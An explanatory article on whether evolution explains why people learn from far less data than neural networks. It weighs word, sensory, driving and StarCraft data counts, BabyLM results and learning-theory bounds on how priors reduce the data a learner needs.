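# Is evolution a fair comparison for how neural networks learn from data?

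## What is the argument from evolution about learning efficiency?

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and self-driving cars, learn from examples and seem to need far more of them than people do. A child talks fluently after hearing a tiny fraction of the text that goes into a language model, and a teenager can drive after a few dozen hours of practice. Some researchers infer that today's learning methods lack something important that the brain has. Others reply with the argument from evolution, which is that this comparison leaves out much of what makes a person a fast learner, because every child inherits a brain that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts from random numbers.

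### Basic concepts

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits spread when their carriers leave more offspring. If a drought leaves an island with only large, hard seeds, finches with deep beaks survive more often than finches with shallow ones, and the next generation has deeper beaks on average. No individual finch learns anything in the process. Within-lifetime learning is the change that experience makes in one animal's brain between conception and death. A rat that finds food in the left arm of a maze goes left the next time, but its pups don't inherit what it learned.

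A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. A network that recognises cats takes the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies these values by adjustable numbers, combines the results and passes them to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for how likely the picture is to show a cat. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, and a large language model has hundreds of billions of them or more. They start out random, so the first scores are worthless. Gradient descent is the usual way to improve them. If the network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 0.2 when the right answer is 1, the training program calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would bring the score closer to 1, and moves each one a little in that direction. It then repeats this with more photographs.

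Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses a vast collection of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts each next token better. After "The capital of France is", the adjustment raises the probability of "Paris". In a later stage, training by reward, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. With a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the number of attempts at hundreds to thousands per task. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained why this kind of learning is slow. If the teacher has no other way to communicate with a pupil, the amount of information the pupil receives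 cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

A trained model can also adapt by using information in its input, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (Knoche, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads the documentation of an unfamiliar programming interface once and then uses the interface correctly.

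Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one person passes a driving test after 20 hours of practice and another needs 60 hours to pass the same test, the first is more sample-efficient. A prior is what a learner assumes, or is built to find likely, before it sees the data. A child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped animal assumes the word means the animal, without seriously considering the stripes, the grass or the act of pointing. That assumption rules out most of the possible meanings before the child hears a second example. A prior can come from inheritance or from earlier learning, and only the inherited part matters to the argument from evolution.

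### The argument in four steps

1. People reach a given skill from far less data than neural networks do.
2. People begin life with dispositions that natural selection shaped, while networks begin training with random parameters.
3. Such dispositions reduce the data that a learner needs.
4. Therefore a comparison that counts only the data of one human lifetime is unfair to networks.

Knoche argues that most of the comparisons that produce shocking ratios are "structurally unfair", because they set a person shaped by evolution and years of experience against a randomly initialised network. This combines two objections, one about evolution and one about experience. A sixteen-year-old learning to drive has watched objects move for sixteen years, and a comparison of driving hours alone leaves that out. But childhood experience is also data, and it can be counted. Patel counts it and still finds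 a very large difference. The argument from evolution becomes a separate argument only once childhood experience has been counted.

A neural network that starts with random parameters still has a prior, because engineers choose how its layers connect, how its parameters change and which error the training reduces. Each of these choices is an inductive bias, meaning a feature of a learner that makes it prefer some generalisations over others. So the argument compares biases that natural selection produced with biases that engineers produced, and it's an open question how much better the evolved ones are.

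Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "unfair" means. It follows if "unfair" means that the comparison omits something relevant, but not if it means that the omission explains the difference, because the premises don't establish how large its effect is. Suppose a network needs 100,000 times as much text as a child, and inborn dispositions cut the child's need by half. All the premises would be true, but a factor of 50,000 would still be unexplained.

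### Where the premises come from

The idea that selection supplies a learner's starting assumptions predates the neural networks it is now applied to. Immanuel Kant had held that space, time and causality are forms that the mind brings to experience rather than deriving from it. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz (1941), in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology*, agreed that these forms come before any individual's experience. He argued that they fit the world for the same reason that a horse's hoof suits the steppe before the horse is born and a fish's fin suits the water before the fish hatches. What is a priori for the individual is thus "in a certain sense" a posteriori, since it arose through the species' long contact with the world. Lorenz called such forms of thought "inherited working hypotheses", which are good enough for survival but liable to fail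 elsewhere, as they do in nuclear physics. He also recognized that fixed structure supports an organism but takes away some of its freedom.

Later writers often shorten this to the statement that the species learned what the individual knows at birth. Lorenz would have objected, since he called it "completely misleading" to trace inherited reactions to "species experience", a notion he connected with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that parents pass on what they acquire in life. Fins suit water because variants arose and those that suited water persisted, not because ancestors learned about water and passed on what they had learned. Saying that a species learns from its past makes evolution sound like a training run over a very large dataset, and whether that comparison is fair is one of the things in dispute.

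The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that learning depends on a standard of similarity that is in some sense innate. To learn a word, a child has to notice that the present situation resembles earlier ones in which people used the word, and that the sound resembles the earlier sounds. But anything resembles anything else in some respect. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all three shapes seemed equally alike to it, it could never form a habit, because it would have no reason to extend the lesson to one new case rather than another. Some standard of similarity must therefore come before learning.

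This proves that every learner has a prior, including neural networks, since a network without one could not generalise to a new photograph. To explain why the human standard of similarity works so well, Quine suggested that, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature, it is presumably a product of natural selection. He added that it changes as a person matures and that science eventually replaces it with other standards. His argument therefore establishes that some minimum is inborn, but not how much more is.

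Eric Baum, a physicist who turned to computer science, made the largest claim for evolution, that most of the computation behind a human mind takes place before the person is born. In *What is Thought?*, Baum (2004) compares the genome to compact source code and the brain to the program that results from running it. He argues that learning is fast because DNA restricts it to meaningful quantities. He treats words as labels for computational modules. In a passage quoted by Palermo (2020) in *Book Review*, he explains that children learn words quickly because their genes already encode a detailed bias towards learning the modules themselves.

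Baum tried to show that evolution had enough trials to find the program in human DNA. He guessed very roughly that evolution went through 10<sup>35</sup> creatures on the way to human beings, and he put the program at about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Blind search would not come close to finding a program that long, since 10<sup>35</sup> trials are only enough to try every string of about 116 bits. But a search method that could find the best program of *n* bits after *n*<sup>4</sup> trials would need roughly 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> trials for 80 million bits, which is fewer than 10<sup>35</sup>. The method is hypothetical, so the calculation shows only that a good enough search could have succeeded. Palermo doubts that the comparison holds even that far, because there is no single scale on which a human being is fitter than an ant, and genes do not have a fixed dataset to reproduce.

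Discussing Baum's book in *Eric Baum*, the physicist Steve Hsu (2009) wrote that most estimates of what artificial intelligence will require include the computing power needed to simulate a brain but omit the computing power needed to evolve one. The argument from evolution is the same objection applied to data. Yet Baum attributed the differences between human and ape cognition largely to nurture, meaning the knowledge that people have accumulated over millennia with the help of language. Even on his account, then, children acquire much of what distinguishes a human learner from an ape within their lifetimes, through teaching and conversation.

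### Two ways of denying it

Critics deny either that selection could have supplied enough, or that it resembles training closely enough to go into the same account.

The objection about supply is based on the size of the genome. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only some of them concern the brain. Patel points out that the largest models occupy terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold anything like their trained parameters. Baum's source code analogy suggests a reply, since a short program can generate a very large structure. But a short program can't generate a large body of arbitrary detail, such as the vocabulary of a particular language. The genome's size therefore limits the kind of information selection can have passed on, though a small inheritance might still save a learner a great deal of data. *The Brain as a Universal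 Learning Machine* describes the underlying dispute as one over how much specialised information the genome specifies and how much an organism acquires through general-purpose learning.

The objection about resemblance concerns which part of AI development evolution should be compared to. Turing proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it, and he expected the builders to need many attempts. He explicitly compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, gives a modern version,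 in which the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, and within-lifetime learning corresponds to the training of the network.

If they are right, training on enormous datasets corresponds to childhood rather than evolution, and it is fair to compare those datasets with what one person learns from in a lifetime. Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a programmer could easily imitate it. His assumption about education has not held for language models. Either a child's brain has much more mechanism than Turing hoped, as Baum believed, or it has a little mechanism that engineers have yet to find.

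### Three claims that people run together

Appeals to evolution usually contain several of the following claims at once:

- Evolution explains why people learn from so little data.
- Evolution is the counterpart of pretraining, so that a newborn child corresponds to a pretrained model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei have both put forward versions of this.
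- The data-hunger of networks is therefore no defect in the way they learn.

Evolution can explain human efficiency even if the other two claims are false. If selection had given people only an excellent learning rule and a few inborn rewards, such as pleasure in novelty, evolution would still explain why children learn quickly, because a child without them would need far more data. But newborns would know nothing about words or cars and would learn all of that through changes in the brain during childhood, so childhood would be the counterpart of pretraining. Networks would also have a real defect, because they would lack a learning rule that somebody could, in principle, write in a few pages of code.

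Patel holds a similar view. He thinks evolution probably found the right hyperparameters (settings engineers fix before training, such as the size of each adjustment) and loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces), but that the equivalent of fitting the parameters still happens within a lifetime. He adds that even if pretraining were catching up with evolution, this would not explain why a pretrained model needs so many expert examples for each further skill, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without so many.

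Byrnes offers another test in a reply to Knoche's essay. He agrees that it is wrong to compare thirty hours of driving lessons with a self-driving company's whole dataset. But he argues that no known algorithm could take in the equivalent of eighteen years of varied experience, practise driving for thirty hours and then drive as well as a person. This test gives the machine as much lifetime data as a person but not what a person inherits, so it doesn't show whether the machine does worse because of its learning rule or because it lacks some knowledge that people are born with.

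The claim that there is no defect would be stronger if the inheritance were large, detailed and hard to write down. A network would then have to recover it from data, so it would be reasonable for it to need a huge dataset. Knoche expects a mixture. Some inborn drives, such as curiosity, may be compact enough for engineers to rediscover, while those that fit the particular circumstances of human ancestors would probably have to be learned again, which would take some computation.

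## How much less data do people need than language models?

### Counting words

The largest ratios come from counting words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words in 18 years, close to his rounded figure of 200 million by adulthood. He estimates that the leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a difference he describes as "close to a million fold".

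Most of the range he gives lies below that. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. A factor of a million would take 200 trillion tokens. Among developers that disclose the size of their training data, DeepSeek reported about 15 trillion tokens for its V3 model and Meta about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which is 75,000 and 200,000 times the human figure. (A word is often slightly more than one token, but that makes little difference at this scale.)

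Recordings of children at home suggest that Patel's guess of 2,000 words an hour is reasonable. Researchers asked 329 English-speaking families around Denver to record a young child once a month, using a small recorder in the child's pocket. Software then estimated how many adult words the child could hear, including words meant for somebody else. After the first few months of life, the average was about 12,600 words in twelve hours, or 1,050 an hour. That is about half of Patel's figure, but it leaves out television, other children and everything a person later reads. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* lists averages from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour across studies of young children. Over 18 years, those rates would give about 100 million to 290 million words. An error in the human figure therefore changes the ratio by a factor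 of about two, much less than the uncertainty about how much text the leading models train on.

The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, used a wider range of estimates. His upper limit assumed a million words of speech a month and two or three books a week, or as many as 400 million words by the age of 20. His lower limit was 100,000 words a month, or about 6 million by the age of five. Language models at the time had trained on between 500 billion and a few trillion tokens, so he put the gap at a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. Training sets have since grown roughly tenfold, which has increased the gap proportionally.

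That growth reveals a weakness in the count, which measures how much data each learner got, while sample efficiency depends on how much it needs. Developers add text because it makes their models better, so the ratio goes up even if a model would need no more text than before to do what a person does. The human figure has the same problem. Frank points out that a child who hears very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. If 6 million words are enough for that, 200 million is far more than a person needs for it. Both figures are upper limits on the data needed, so nobody can tell from their ratio alone whether 50,000 is too high or too low.

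### Counting what people see

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated how much visual data they receive in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. About two million nerve fibres connect the eyes to the brain. If each carries 10 bytes a second, and a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years, the child's brain receives about 1.15 million gigabytes. A large language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, receives 20,000 gigabytes. On these figures, the four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as the model.

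Several of these numbers need correcting. Measurements on guinea-pig eyes suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes (80 bits). The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps a fifth to the information instead of doubling it. The largest openly documented text collections have grown to about 40 trillion tokens. Stored text also takes up more space than the information in it requires, because much of it is predictable. For example, almost any reader can guess the word after "the United States of". If a token covers four characters and each character carries about one bit, a token carries about 4 bits of information rather than the 16 it takes up in storage. The table applies both sets of assumptions to a child's first twelve years.

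| | LeCun's assumptions | Corrected assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per nerve fibre | 80 bits a second | about 10 bits a second |
| Fibres, allowing for overlap between the eyes | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Waking time up to age 12 | 200 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| Visual input up to age 12 | 32,000 trillion bits | 2,400 trillion bits |
| Text collection | 10 trillion tokens at 16 bits | 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits |
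| Information in the text | 160 trillion bits | 160 trillion bits |
| Visual input divided by text | 200 | 15 |

Even the factor of 15 overstates how much data vision provides relative to text. The calculation removes the predictable part of the text, but from vision it removes only what the retina filters out before the signal reaches the optic nerve. A child who spends an hour in the same room keeps receiving much the same picture, and all of it counts. If text also counts at its full stored size, the ratio falls to about 4. The table also leaves out the images and video that many current models train on.

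Patel arrives at a much smaller total, estimating that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through the senses by adulthood. Even a model trained on only 10 trillion tokens has then had about a hundred times as much data as a person who has taken in 100 billion. The two counts conflict because they convert vision into tokens differently. Eighteen years contain about 380 million waking seconds, so 100 billion tokens is roughly 260 tokens a second. The corrected figure for the eyes is 12 million bits a second, as much information as 3 million text tokens, which is more than 10,000 times Patel's rate. The right conversion depends on how much of the detail in a scene a learner can use, which neither count measures. A child learning the word "cup", for example, gains little from the exact pattern of light on the table behind it.

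### People born blind, deaf or deafblind

If visual data explained why people need so few words, people born blind should need many more words than others or reason much less well. Patel replies that they have the same general intelligence as everyone else and lack only what depends directly on sight. He cites no study, but few people would dispute this. Their intelligence is good evidence that a learner can reach human competence without the huge amount of data that sight provides. Blind children hear about as much speech as sighted children, so the gap between the number of words they learn from and the number a language model learns from is just as large.

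Blind children's learning is weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole matters little. A blind child still learns what a cup is by holding it, filling it and dropping it. Touch and sight carry much of the same information about shape and weight, so one can stand in for the other. It is also uncertain how much data the other senses supply. One guess is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own movements together supply about as much as the eyes do. A blind 12-year-old would then still have received around 15 times the information in the text collection. Another guess is that vision accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total. In that case, the other senses would supply less than a sixth of the information in the text, and the case against the sensory explanation would be much stronger.

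Patel also argues that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully intelligent, but he gives no count of the signs they see. A deaf child in a signing family sees sentences all day, much as a hearing child hears them, so it isn't obvious that the deaf child gets much less language. People who are both deaf and blind would be better evidence because they lack the two richest senses. But the best-known example, Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old and later had years of individual teaching.

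None of this shows what evolution contributes. A blind child might manage without sight because of inherited expectations about objects and space, or because the brain has a learning method that extracts more from touch and speech.

### Giving a model a child's amount of text

A more direct test is to give a network as much language as a child gets and see how much it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, does this in two main tracks, where teams train a model on at most 100 million or 10 million words. For the larger track, the organisers provide 29 million words of transcribed conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, and the rest from adult conversation (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Teams may use other text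 within the limit.

Much of the testing uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The main collection, BLiMP, has 67,000 such pairs. Individual adults agree with the expected answers about 90 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among them agrees 96 per cent of the time.

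*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best models from the competition and from related research. GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024 round, scored highest on BLiMP, with 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. That is close to an individual adult's score. Children reportedly process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, so GPT-BERT and children learn from comparable amounts of language.

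Models do much worse on constructions that are rare in what children hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who always moved the first "is" would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children seldom hear sentences that rule out this simpler rule, but they learn the correct one. A version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, scored 65 per cent on a set of such constructions after training on 10 million words. It hardly beat chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that human-level grammar still takes "inhuman amounts of data", though they add that this does not prove that children are born with rules specific to language.

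Models trained on small datasets also lag behind people in using new information. The organisers of the 2025 round wanted to test models by giving them instructions in their input, but Charpentier and colleagues found that the training data was too small for reliable in-context learning. They cite research in which the internal circuits that support this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 12 to 25 times the 200 million words in Patel's estimate, and a person who has heard far less can follow the rules of an unfamiliar game. This comparison covers only the first appearance of the circuits, not how much text a model would need to follow instructions as well as a person.

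The comparison favours the models in some respects. Since 2025 they have been allowed to go through their training text about ten times, so a model in the larger track can train on a billion words in total. The organisers defend this by saying that people can return to their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence only once, and that the organisers have not justified treating memory as a repetition of the data. The most successful models also learn partly by filling in gaps in sentences, using the words on both sides, whereas a listener has to understand a sentence before hearing how it ends. Models of this kind also took the top two places among 18 teams in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026). GPT-BERT's training text included material from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, so GPT-BERT benefited indirectly from far more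 than 100 million words.

In other respects children have the advantage, because they can see what people are talking about and talk back. Attempts to give models something similar have achieved little so far. The organisers offered a track with 2.9 million captioned images, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the 2025 entries beat the organisers' baseline models. In another track, a larger model could correct the learner's sentences. Some entries there beat the baseline, but none did better than the models that learned from text alone. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model that learned from dialogue and then from rewards for good replies. Every version scored close to chance on BLiMP. The best scored 56 per cent, while the baseline scored 72 per cent.

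The kind of text makes little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia, although a more childlike mixture worked better on other tests. Putting simple sentences before difficult ones did not reliably help either. So it seems unlikely that children learn faster mainly because adults speak to them in simpler or better-chosen sentences. The failure with images is harder to interpret, because a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for handling an object while someone names it, and the problem may also lie in how the models combined pictures with text.

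A network trained on a child's amount of text thus comes fairly close to adults on common grammar but falls well short on rare constructions and on learning from instructions. A single ratio for "language" is therefore misleading. Ten times as much text raised GPT-BERT's score by five percentage points, while five times as much did not improve GPT-2's questions, so the amount of data needed to catch up must differ between abilities. The results of the 2026 round, which adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, are due at a workshop in Budapest in late October.

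### Driving and StarCraft

For other skills, the ratio depends heavily on whether a person's earlier life counts as data. Patel assumes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, or around 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software, or about 330 million hours at the same speed. These totals are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's 20 hours of practice.

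But a sixteen-year-old has also been awake for more than 93,000 hours. If all of those hours count, Waymo's factor falls to about 70 and Tesla's to about 3,600. Patel estimates that the difference is three to four orders of magnitude or more, even including earlier life. Tesla's factor fits that estimate, but Waymo's is too low if only road miles count. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and counting 3 billion of them would raise its factor to about 1,000.

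Miles driven are only a rough measure of a self-driving system's training data. They can overstate it, because a company need not train on every mile its cars record, and many of the miles came after the software could already drive. Counting every waking hour of childhood overstates the human's data, because time spent watching traffic from the back seat presumably helps a new driver more than time spent on piano lessons. The true ratio for driving could lie almost anywhere between the ratios these counts give.

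Counting a person's earlier life changes the comparison much less for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned from 971,000 games between people, or 18.5 years of play at about ten minutes per game. It then played against versions of itself for what works out at roughly 13,300 years before it reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league. A person can become competitive in well under a year of playing time. Even if we allow the person a full year, AlphaStar needed more than 13,000 times as much play. Adding the waking hours from 20 years of life to the person's total reduces the factor to about 930.

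Counting a person's earlier life cuts the ratio for driving by a factor of more than 4,000, but the ratio for StarCraft only by about 14, because a year of play is already a sizeable part of a young person's waking life. If only the human games count as AlphaStar's data, because it produced the rest itself, its 18.5 years are about 1.3 times the person's total. But the program did not reach Grandmaster on the human games alone. Leaving out the games it played against itself makes sense for estimating how much human play a developer has to collect, but in a comparison with a human player, whose practice games all count, it omits most of what the program learned from.

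These calculations limit how much evolution has to explain, but they don't measure what it supplied. For driving, explaining a factor of 70 or even 3,600 requires a much smaller inherited advantage than explaining a factor of 17 million.

### What counts as the same performance

All these ratios are fair only if the person and the machine end up equally good, and in driving they usually don't. A teenager who has just passed a driving test is a beginner, while a company that wants to run driverless cars has to prepare them for rare dangers that most new drivers have never faced. The company needs some of its extra data to meet that higher standard.

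The mismatch is greater with language models. A large model can explain a rule of Roman law, translate between dozens of languages and suggest why a chemical reaction failed. No person can do all of that, and nobody could learn it from 200 million words, because that much text would leave out most of the facts. Models in 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next token, which is the task used in pretraining. If that were the standard, we know of no amount of ordinary human experience that would be enough to meet it, so the ratio would have no meaning.

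A fair comparison would choose a level of ability that people reach, such as the conversation and reasoning of an ordinary 18-year-old, and measure how much text a model needs to reach it. Frank notes that researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help, and he calls for tests that both can take. He still expects a gap, because adults can pass most of the tests researchers give language models after seeing far less text. The BabyLM results support this expectation, since forming a question and following new instructions don't require an encyclopedic memory.

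Nobody knows how much of the gap is due to the extra knowledge, and the data doesn't divide neatly, because a page about Roman law also teaches grammar. But even if 99 per cent of a 40-trillion-token collection served only to teach things that no single person knows, the remaining 400 billion tokens would still be about 2,000 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

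## How does a prior reduce the data a learner needs?

A prior rules out some answers in advance or treats them as less likely, so the learner has less to work out from the data. Quine argued that learning is impossible without a prior. Learning theory makes his argument precise and, in simple cases, gives the number of examples that a particular prior saves.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose a panel has ten switches and a lamp. The switches have 1,024 possible settings, and a hidden rule determines whether the lamp is on or off at each one, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible rules. A learner starts out considering every rule equally likely, then sees the lamp at 1,000 of the settings. For any setting it has not seen, each rule that fits the observations and has the lamp on there can be paired with a rule that is identical except that the lamp is off there. Exactly half of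 the remaining rules therefore predict each outcome, and the learner can still only guess.

David Wolpert, a mathematician and physicist, proved general results of this kind in the 1990s, known as the "no free lunch" theorems. Averaged over every possible problem, any two algorithms do equally well, so an algorithm that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) describes the theorems' central message as being that learning from data requires making assumptions about it.

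The theorems depend on giving every possible problem the same weight. Nearly all of the 2<sup>1,024</sup> rules for the lamp have no pattern, and real lamps don't behave like that. Chollet notes that the problems we meet are a special selection, because our universe's physical laws favour some regularities over others. So the theorems don't imply that all learners are equally good in practice. They also don't establish how much bias a learner needs, and a mild preference for simple rules might be enough for many purposes.

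Human abilities also depend on how well a bias fits the problem. Chollet cites experiments in which people looked for the shortest route through points on a flat map. With few points, they quickly found nearly the best route. When asked for the longest route instead, they did worse than a program that went to the farthest remaining point each time. Chollet attributes this to people solving such puzzles by eye, using brain mechanisms that evolved for navigation.

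### What a wrong prior costs

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat described the cost of priors in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). Imagine training the same learner many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. Bias, in a narrower sense than inductive bias, is the difference between its average answer and the truth. Variance measures how much its answers scatter from sample to sample. Leaving aside noise that nobody could predict, the expected squared error is:

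expected squared error = bias² + variance

For example, a biologist might want to know the average weight of a bird species whose individual weights have a standard deviation of 20 grams. If she weighs *n* birds and takes the mean, her estimate has no bias and a variance of 400/*n*. If she weighs none and assumes that the birds weigh the same as a related species, her estimate has no variance, but it may be biased. If the assumption is wrong by 5 grams, its squared error is 25, so it is as accurate as weighing 16 birds, which has an expected squared error of 400/16 = 25.

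But the assumption's expected squared error stays at 25 no matter how many birds the biologist weighs, while the error from her measurements would fall to 4 after 100 birds. She can do better by combining the two and giving her measurements more weight as they accumulate.

A very flexible neural network can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but with few examples its answers depend heavily on which ones it gets. Geman and colleagues argued that such a learner would need impractically many examples for problems like vision, and that designers should build in biases that suit the problem.

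### How many examples are enough?

When a learner chooses from a finite set of hypotheses, a short calculation gives a number of examples that is sufficient:

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

- *m* is the number of examples.
- |*H*| is the number of hypotheses in the set *H*.
- ε is the largest share of new cases that the learner may get wrong.
- δ is the largest acceptable probability that it ends up with a hypothesis worse than that.
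- ln is the natural logarithm.

The calculation assumes that one of the hypotheses is correct, that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the new cases, and that the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all of its examples. A hypothesis that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* examples with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. There are at most |*H*| such hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them fits every example is at most |*H*|e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

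Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05. With 2<sup>100</sup> hypotheses, ln |*H*| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so 20 × 72.3, or about 1,450 examples, are enough. A prior that leaves only 2<sup>20</sup> hypotheses reduces this to about 340. The prior narrows the choice by 80 bits, and each bit reduces the number of examples by about 14.

The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so a prior must exclude a great many hypotheses to save much data. To cut the 1,450 examples roughly in half, it must rule out all but about one in 10<sup>15</sup>, leaving about 2<sup>50</sup>. An inherited prior that strong can still be simple enough to state in a single sentence. With all 2<sup>1,024</sup> rules for the lamp, the formula gives about 14,260 examples. If the learner knows that a single switch controls the lamp, only 20 rules remain, because any of the ten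 switches could turn it on in either the up or the down position. The formula then gives 120 examples.

Both numbers of examples are enough, but a learner can manage with fewer. A learner that only memorised would see 95 per cent of the settings within about 3,000 random examples. A learner that knows about the single switch needs only about nine, because each random setting rules out about half of the wrong rules that remain. The prior therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of more than 300, while dividing one bound by the other gives about 120. Such bounds show how a prior can reduce the data a learner needs, but their ratio doesn't measure the size of the reduction.

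A prior can also make some hypotheses more probable than others without excluding any. If it gives the correct hypothesis a probability *p* and the learner picks the most probable hypothesis that fits the data, the same reasoning works with ln(1/*p*) in place of ln |*H*|. A misleading prior increases the data needed but doesn't make learning impossible. If it gave the correct hypothesis a probability of only 2<sup>−200</sup>, the number of examples sufficient for learning would rise to about 2,830, roughly twice the number for 2<sup>100</sup> equally probable hypotheses.

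### Learning a prior from related tasks

Someone or something has to supply the prior. In Jonathan Baxter's model (*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, 2000), it comes from experience of many related tasks, such as telling a handwritten A from other characters, or telling a B from other characters. Straightening slightly rotated characters helps with all of these tasks, but a learner that has seen only one task can't know which of its processing steps are useful in general.

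Baxter's learner starts with a family of hypothesis sets. An outer loop, a slow process that shapes the learner, looks for a set that contains good solutions to many tasks. An inner loop then searches that set for the solution to each particular task. In one version, the outer loop fits a neural network with *W* weights that turns the input into *k* useful features, such as the strokes in a character. All tasks share this network, and each task needs only a simple combination of the features. For a fixed accuracy, and leaving out constant factors, the number of examples that suffices for each of *n* tasks grows as:

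*k* + *W*/*n*

With 10 features and 100,000 shared weights, learning one task alone takes 100,010 examples in these units. When 1,000 tasks are learned together, each needs 110, and with 100,000 tasks, each needs 11. Once the features are learned, a new task takes 10.

Learning the features still takes data, so the total over all tasks is *nk* + *W*. The learner needs *W* only once for all the tasks together. This is the exact sense in which data used in an outer loop can reduce the data needed in the inner loop. If natural selection works like such an outer loop, the lives of a child's ancestors supplied *W*, and the child needs only *k*.

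The guarantee for new tasks also requires the outer loop to see many tasks, on the order of *W*. Baxter could not prove that so many are necessary, and the number needed may be far smaller. In an experiment he reports, a network with several hundred thousand parameters learned features from 400 Japanese characters. These features were good enough for classifying about 2,600 other characters not used in training.

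A more important limit is that the new tasks must come from the same distribution as the old ones. Features that work for recognising Japanese characters are not guaranteed to work for recognising faces. Even for tasks from the same distribution, the guarantee covers only the average error. If that average is 2 per cent, up to a fifth of the tasks could have errors of 10 per cent or more.

The outer loop also needs a bias, which Baxter calls "hyper-bias". If the only set available contains every possible function, the outer loop has no other set to choose and can't reduce the data the learner needs. Baxter argues that choosing a suitable family of sets is often much easier than choosing the right set. An engineer can assume that some useful features exist without knowing what they are.

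### A short rule can save many examples

The design of a network can supply a prior without any outer loop. A fully connected network gives each unit in its first layer a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network moves a small filter across the picture and uses the same few weights at every position. Engineers have long attributed the success of convolutional networks with images to their better inductive bias. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the difference in how much data the two kinds of network need can be very large.

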